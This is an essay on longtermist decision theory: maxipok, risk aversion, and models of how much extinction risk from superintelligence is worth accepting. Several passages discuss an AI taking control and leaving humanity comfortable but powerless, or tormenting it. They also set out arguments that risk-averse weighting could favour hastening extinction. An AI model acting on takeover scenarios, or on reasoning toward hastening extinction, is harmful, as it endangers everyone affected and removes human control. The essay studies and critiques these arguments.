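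If the weaker Dichotomy is true, maxipok is a good guide to what to worry about. Suppose ten lock-ins are equally likely. Nine would leave the future with 5% of its value, and the tenth would leave it with 50%. The nine severe ones account for about 94% of the expected loss, so someone who ignored the mild one would overlook very little of it.

Maxipok is less reliable for deciding what to work on, because the mild lock-in may be easier to prevent. If a year's work could reduce the chance of a severe lock-in by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of the mild one by a full point, the first option would gain 0.095 and the second 0.5. Beckstead's point about big problems applies here too. The weaker Dichotomy doesn't help with the world government example, which specifies a small, permanent loss. Such choices may be rare, but people who face one need something other than maxipok. Cotton-Barratt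 himself had previously argued that other rules might work better than a strong form of maxipok, even if Dichotomy is roughly true.

### Futures worse than extinction

The line between OK and catastrophic outcomes also groups very different catastrophes together. Painless extinction and a galaxy full of beings in permanent agony both count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok treats them as equally bad. Some writers use a separate term, s-risk, for the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

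Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the galaxy in agony −1,000. One policy leaves a 10% chance of extinction. Another removes that risk but creates a 9% chance of the galaxy in agony. Under maxipok, the second policy is better because it has a 91% chance of an OK outcome, compared with 90% for the first. But the first policy has an expected value of 90, and the second has an expected value of 1 (91 − 90).

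MacAskill and Assadi's formula also misses this difference, although their discussion of Infernotopia shows that they take such futures seriously. The formula needs a third part, (1 − P_x)(C_x − C_b), where C is the value of the future if a catastrophe happens. If the first policy is the baseline, this part is 0.09 × (−1,000 − 0) = −90, which far outweighs the gain of 1 from the lower chance of catastrophe. The third part would also count the work of someone who could not change the chance of a catastrophe but could make it less cruel.

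Bostrom acknowledged in his reply to Beckstead that reducing the chance of outcomes with negative value is "obviously important" and listed it among the effects that the simple concept of existential risk doesn't capture.

Whether the distant future could contain vast numbers of lives worse than death depends partly on whether the victims would be free to die. The forum reader who raised the objection about large numbers of groups assumed they would be, and reasoned that people with such lives would choose to end them, except where someone created suffering deliberately as a threat. But farmed animals have no such choice, and neither would conscious companions in a tyrant's private simulation, unless the AI running it allowed them one.

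People who agree that such a future is worse than extinction can still disagree about how much worse. If the agony in the example were worth only −100, the second policy's expected value would be 82 rather than 1. Someone who gave very strong priority to preventing suffering might choose −1,000,000. Using three labels, for acceptable futures, lost futures and futures worse than extinction, would modestly improve on maxipok. People could then see that the second policy is dangerous, but they would still need numbers to decide how much risk of extinction to accept to avoid a small risk of agony.

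### Reasons to keep a line

Nobody can measure those numbers. A careful analyst might say that the world government would reduce the future's value by somewhere between 0 and 20%. The total in the example would then lie anywhere between +1 and −19, so it would not help a government decide.

People can also invent numbers to suit themselves. A president could claim that his permanent rule would make the future 5% better, and that this justifies an extra 3% risk of a war that kills everyone. If there was no risk before and the future was worth 100, his plan loses 3 in existential impact and gains 4.85 in trajectory impact, for a net gain of 1.85. Nobody can prove that his 5% is wrong. Under maxipok he would have no argument, because he would be raising the chance of catastrophe. A simple rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer may do less harm than an exact calculation done by someone who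 wants a particular result.

Drawing a line between catastrophic and other outcomes still requires judgement, since someone has to decide whether a future has lost most of its value. But a rough comparison is often enough, because people can tell that a dead planet is far worse than a thriving one without agreeing on how much either is worth.

Laws need a line because courts can't apply an estimate of expected value, and a line also helps rival governments reach agreements. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on how much a permanent world parliament would be worth, or on which values should guide the settlement of other planets, but they could still agree not to build something that might kill everyone. That agreement would cover much less than maxipok, because the two governments might not agree that a comfortable future without human control was a catastrophe. The easiest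 line to agree on may therefore be closer to violent extinction than to Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom himself defended maxipok by arguing that a principle can become too safe to be useful. Repeatedly weakening maxipok to avoid objections would reduce it to something like "do what is best", which he said would leave a philosopher in "perfect sterility". Cotton-Barratt welcomed MacAskill and Assadi's practical suggestions, which include a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources in space. But he made the related complaint that they hadn't argued that people who pursued such projects would do more good than people who followed maxipok.

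MacAskill and Assadi still use a threshold, but a much lower one. They want people who care about the long-term future to work on "grand challenges", which they define as events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. The world government easily qualifies, since it would lower expected value by about 4%. An event can also qualify because it might make the future better, so one that meets the threshold may turn out well or badly.

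## How risk aversion changes the comparison

Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one whose average payoff is the same or higher. Most people distinguish between a certain 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the two have the same expected value. The previous section gave a choice between a comfortable, powerless future for certain, worth 40, and an even chance of a free future, worth 100, or extinction, worth 0. The gamble has the higher expected value, but it wouldn't be strange to take the 40.

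People use "risk aversion" for at least three attitudes. Someone may think that extra consumption matters less to people the more they already have, that the total value of a world has a ceiling, or that bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities give them. These attitudes can lead to opposite advice about AI, and giving extra weight to bad outcomes can even favour human extinction.

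### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for a much richer world. His answer depends on utility, here a number for how good a year of life is for the person living it. The utility of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

where log is the natural logarithm. The curvature, γ, controls how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. Death counts as 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

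Jones set ū from how much Americans value staying alive. A typical estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using AI. But as they get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

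With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), people would stop after 40 years, 55 times richer and having taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having taken a 4% chance. If the annual risk were 2%, they shouldn't start in either case, because the expected loss would be 2% of six, or 12%, which is more than the gain from growth.

#### Ten times richer or dead

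A single gamble, in which AI either makes everyone's consumption ten times larger or kills everyone, shows the effect of curvature more directly. If today's consumption is 1 and extra consumption initially adds utility at a rate of 1, today's life is worth 6 in Jones's calibration.

With logarithmic utility, the richer life is worth 6 + log 10, or about 8.30. If p is the chance of death, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × 8.30. This equals 6, the value of life without the gamble, when p is about 28%, so the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is lower than that. The limit is much lower when the utility function is more curved.

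| Curvature | Value of life at ten times today's consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

At curvature 3, the average American's life is already worth 6 out of a possible 6.5, so even unlimited wealth can add only 0.5. Jones gives a still lower limit of 2.6% for unlimited consumption at this curvature. In his version, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, so people who refuse the gamble get richer anyway.

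The limits also depend on how much a person already consumes. At curvature 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 26% risk for a tenfold increase in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 6%. Jones concluded that poor people would be more willing than rich people to take such gambles. There may therefore be no single level of risk that suits everyone, even if people agree about the dangers and have the same curvature.

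These figures are for one kind of catastrophe, in which everyone dies. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree with this, as Parfit did.

### When AI also lengthens lives

High curvature supports caution only if the main benefit of AI is wealth. Jones also considered an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in his fuller model, which includes ordinary economic growth.

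| Curvature | Consumption grows 10% a year | The same, with longer lives | Unlimited consumption | The same, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In this model, a tenth car adds little for someone who already has nine, but an extra year of life keeps its value however many years a person has had. Years gained can therefore make up for a risk of losing years. At curvature 3, a person should accept about fourteen times as much risk for 10% growth with longer lives as for 10% growth alone.

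Concern for future generations reverses this if AI brings only wealth. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero as the planner gives later generations more weight, because extinction would sacrifice an enormous future and the possible gain is limited. But if AI also lengthens lives, all those generations benefit, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even at curvature 3. In a simpler case, he assumes that the same number of people are born each year and that AI doubles how long they live. The population doubles too, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

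#### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches an even higher figure by considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, so launching superintelligence raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

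The limit is much lower on less generous assumptions. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. At Bostrom's medium discount rate, where people care 3% less about each successive year, the limit for the 1,400-year life would be about 44%.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life, since few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of research in health economics. At that value, a person would refuse the coin flip but, if we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lengths, should still accept a 93% risk of death for the longer life. Someone who thought that a life was complete at about seventy would accept far less risk. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people lose interest in more years mainly when they expect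 to spend them ill or lonely.

He thinks companies may do better to wait than to launch as soon as they can if safety research is lowering the risk, and he expects that research to progress fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Old, ill and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, and young, healthy and comfortable people from a later one.

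Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people might be one part of a more complete view.

That seems a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also limits how far anyone should rely on the 97%. If future generations count, the patient on the operating table is all of humanity, which may have far more than 40 years to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

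### The guaranteed utopia

Jones's limit is on how good a single year of one person's life can be, so a world with ten times as many happy people can still be ten times as good. If total value had a ceiling instead, the larger world might be hardly better.

An example from *Beyond Existential Risk* makes such a ceiling attractive. The choice is between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance that humanity soon dies out painlessly. MacAskill and Assadi's own intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble.

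If the utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble has the higher expected value whenever the better future is worth more than 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value and would always refuse the gamble must therefore think that no future is worth more than 1,000 times as much as the utopia. This limit is weak, because a future could still be 500 times as good as the utopia, and the utopia would then have missed nearly all the available value.

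Refusing the gamble also doesn't prove that a person believes in a ceiling. They might refuse because it will almost certainly kill everyone now alive. Or they might think the better future has no limit but give extra weight to the chance of extinction.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which people can give bad outcomes extra weight without valuing good ones any less. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, because Sheila gets as much pleasure from the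 hundredth new species as from the first.

Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, worth u1, u2 and u3 from worst to best. Its risk-weighted value is

u1 + R(chance of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + R(chance of u3) × (u3 − u2)

The risk-weighted value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus the gain from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person's R shrinks the chances. With R(p) = p^1.5, for example, a 50% chance counts as about 35% and a 10% chance as about 3%.

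With that function, Sheila would rather see 36 species for certain than take the even chance of 100. For the same reason, the comfortable, powerless future, worth 40, is better than an even chance of a free future or extinction, because that gamble is now worth only about 35. In the utopia example, even with no ceiling on value, the gamble is worth taking only if the better future is worth more than about 32,000 times as much as the utopia.

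One reader of the forum post *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* suggested a simpler explanation for Sheila's choice. She might feel terrible if she saw no birds. If that disappointment took away more than two birds' worth of pleasure, ordinary expected value would favour the safe trip too. This explanation wouldn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to feel disappointed.

Buchak's theory also allows a pattern of choices that many people consider irrational. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes someone who prefers a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 98% chance of the same benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the small benefit from the 98% of cases where both options provide it leaves a choice between a 2% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of the large one, and the person may switch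 to the large one. Many decision theorists think that what two options have in common shouldn't affect which is better. Buchak's defenders reply that it can, because it affects whether one of the options is safe.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew applied Buchak's theory to the longtermist case for securing a long and good future. He measured value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, so ten billion people living that happily for a billion years are worth 10^19. The last column shows each future's weight when R(p) = p^1.5.

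| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He then imagined two charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other, which works for a peaceful end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion.

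Under expected value, preventing extinction is clearly better. It makes the miserable future slightly more likely, but the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, and the gain equals about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. A person who uses these weights should prefer the charity that hastens extinction, because it lowers the chance of the worst outcome.

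That conclusion applies only to people who are risk-averse enough. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together on a mountain. They agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad falling would be, but five would risk going on and three would not. The leader has to decide without consulting them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He infers that when a choice could harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the most risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is willing to take risks might have to choose the quiet end.

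He doesn't claim to know whether we should accept this result or reject one of the assumptions behind it, and he says he doesn't want the paper to change anyone's giving.

#### Replies to Pettigrew

The result depends on what counts as valuable. Great art and science might add value to the happy future that nothing in the miserable one cancels out. If they made the happy future three times as valuable, preventing extinction would again be the better choice with the weights in the table. But Pettigrew found that at a slightly higher level of risk aversion, even making it eight times as valuable would not be enough.

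Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make the most practical objection, which is that someone who fears a long miserable future can try to prevent permanent dictatorship, war or factory farming instead of making extinction more likely. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, one by making good futures more likely and the other by making extinction more likely, the first is better whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction. People want children, so a serious attempt would probably involve violence or disaster, which could make a miserable future more likely.

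Counting future people's attitudes to risk creates another difficulty, because our choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory but no better. The earlier child would grow up to dislike risk and the later one to enjoy it. If she goes by the attitudes of the child she will actually have, then whichever choice she makes, she should have made the other.

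*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* adds that no known principle for combining people's prospects both works when the population varies and respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. A person who will exist in only one of Pettigrew's four futures doesn't have prospects across all of them, so it is unclear what respecting their attitude to risk would involve.

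These replies weaken the case for hastening extinction more than the case for risk aversion. A donor could accept Buchak's theory, refuse to count other people's attitudes, and spend everything on preventing dictatorships.

### Caution about what

Risk-averse people want to avoid the worst outcome, so their advice depends on which outcomes they include in the comparison. In the choice between the comfortable, powerless future and an even chance of freedom or extinction, extinction was the worst outcome, so risk aversion favoured powerlessness.

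Now suppose the ruling AI might not stay kind. There is a 95% chance that people remain comfortable, worth 40, and a 5% chance that the AI torments them forever, worth −100. With the same R, accepting its rule is worth −100 + 0.95^1.5 × 140, or about 30. The gamble is still worth about 35, so the same risk-averse person should now choose an even chance of extinction to avoid the risk of something worse.

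People can agree on every probability and still disagree about which outcome is worst. Someone who thinks permanent subjection is worse than death could accept a high risk of extinction to prevent a takeover, and still be cautious by their own standards. Advice to "be cautious about AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the outcome to avoid is extinction, powerlessness or endless suffering. A pause in AI development might reduce one of these risks and increase another, for example if governments enforced it with surveillance that made a permanent dictatorship easier to establish.

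### Gambling with other people's lives

These calculations leave out whether the people at risk agreed to take part. One objection is that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent, however good the average result. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty of this kind explains the hikers' case better than Pettigrew's principle does. On their account, the leader should turn back because going on could seriously injure people who haven't agreed to the danger. But a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing how that patient feels about risk in general. They don't claim that the duty exists, only that it fits common intuitions better.

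Bostrom's surgical analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes its risks on eight billion people, including many who would have refused. A dying woman may accept a 90% risk for her own cure, but that doesn't entitle her to accept it for her neighbours. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. People who object on grounds of consent usually think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

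One way to include this objection in the calculation is to give a death caused by someone else's gamble a utility below 0. With a utility of −6, the largest acceptable risk in the tenfold gamble with logarithmic utility falls from 28% to 16%. But any finite penalty leaves some risk worth taking, so it doesn't capture the objection that the gamble is wrong in itself. An unlimited penalty would forbid far too much, since anyone who drives a car puts other people at a slight risk of death.

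A numerical method can include the objection more faithfully by applying it before any averaging. Pettigrew describes this approach when he discusses duties to past generations. Duties first rule out some options, and the calculation is then used to choose among the rest. A rule against imposing serious risks of death would exclude launching a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, however much it might increase consumption or lifespan. It would also exclude any plan to end humanity by force, so the risk-averse weights would never be applied to such a plan.

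A rule against imposing serious risks on people without their consent still requires someone to decide how large a risk is serious and whose consent is enough. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, a majority vote would still risk the lives of those who voted no, and people who don't exist yet can't vote. If the rule only forbade risking people's lives, it would permit an AI to take control and leave everyone comfortable. To rule out that takeover, it would have to forbid deciding people's future without their consent.
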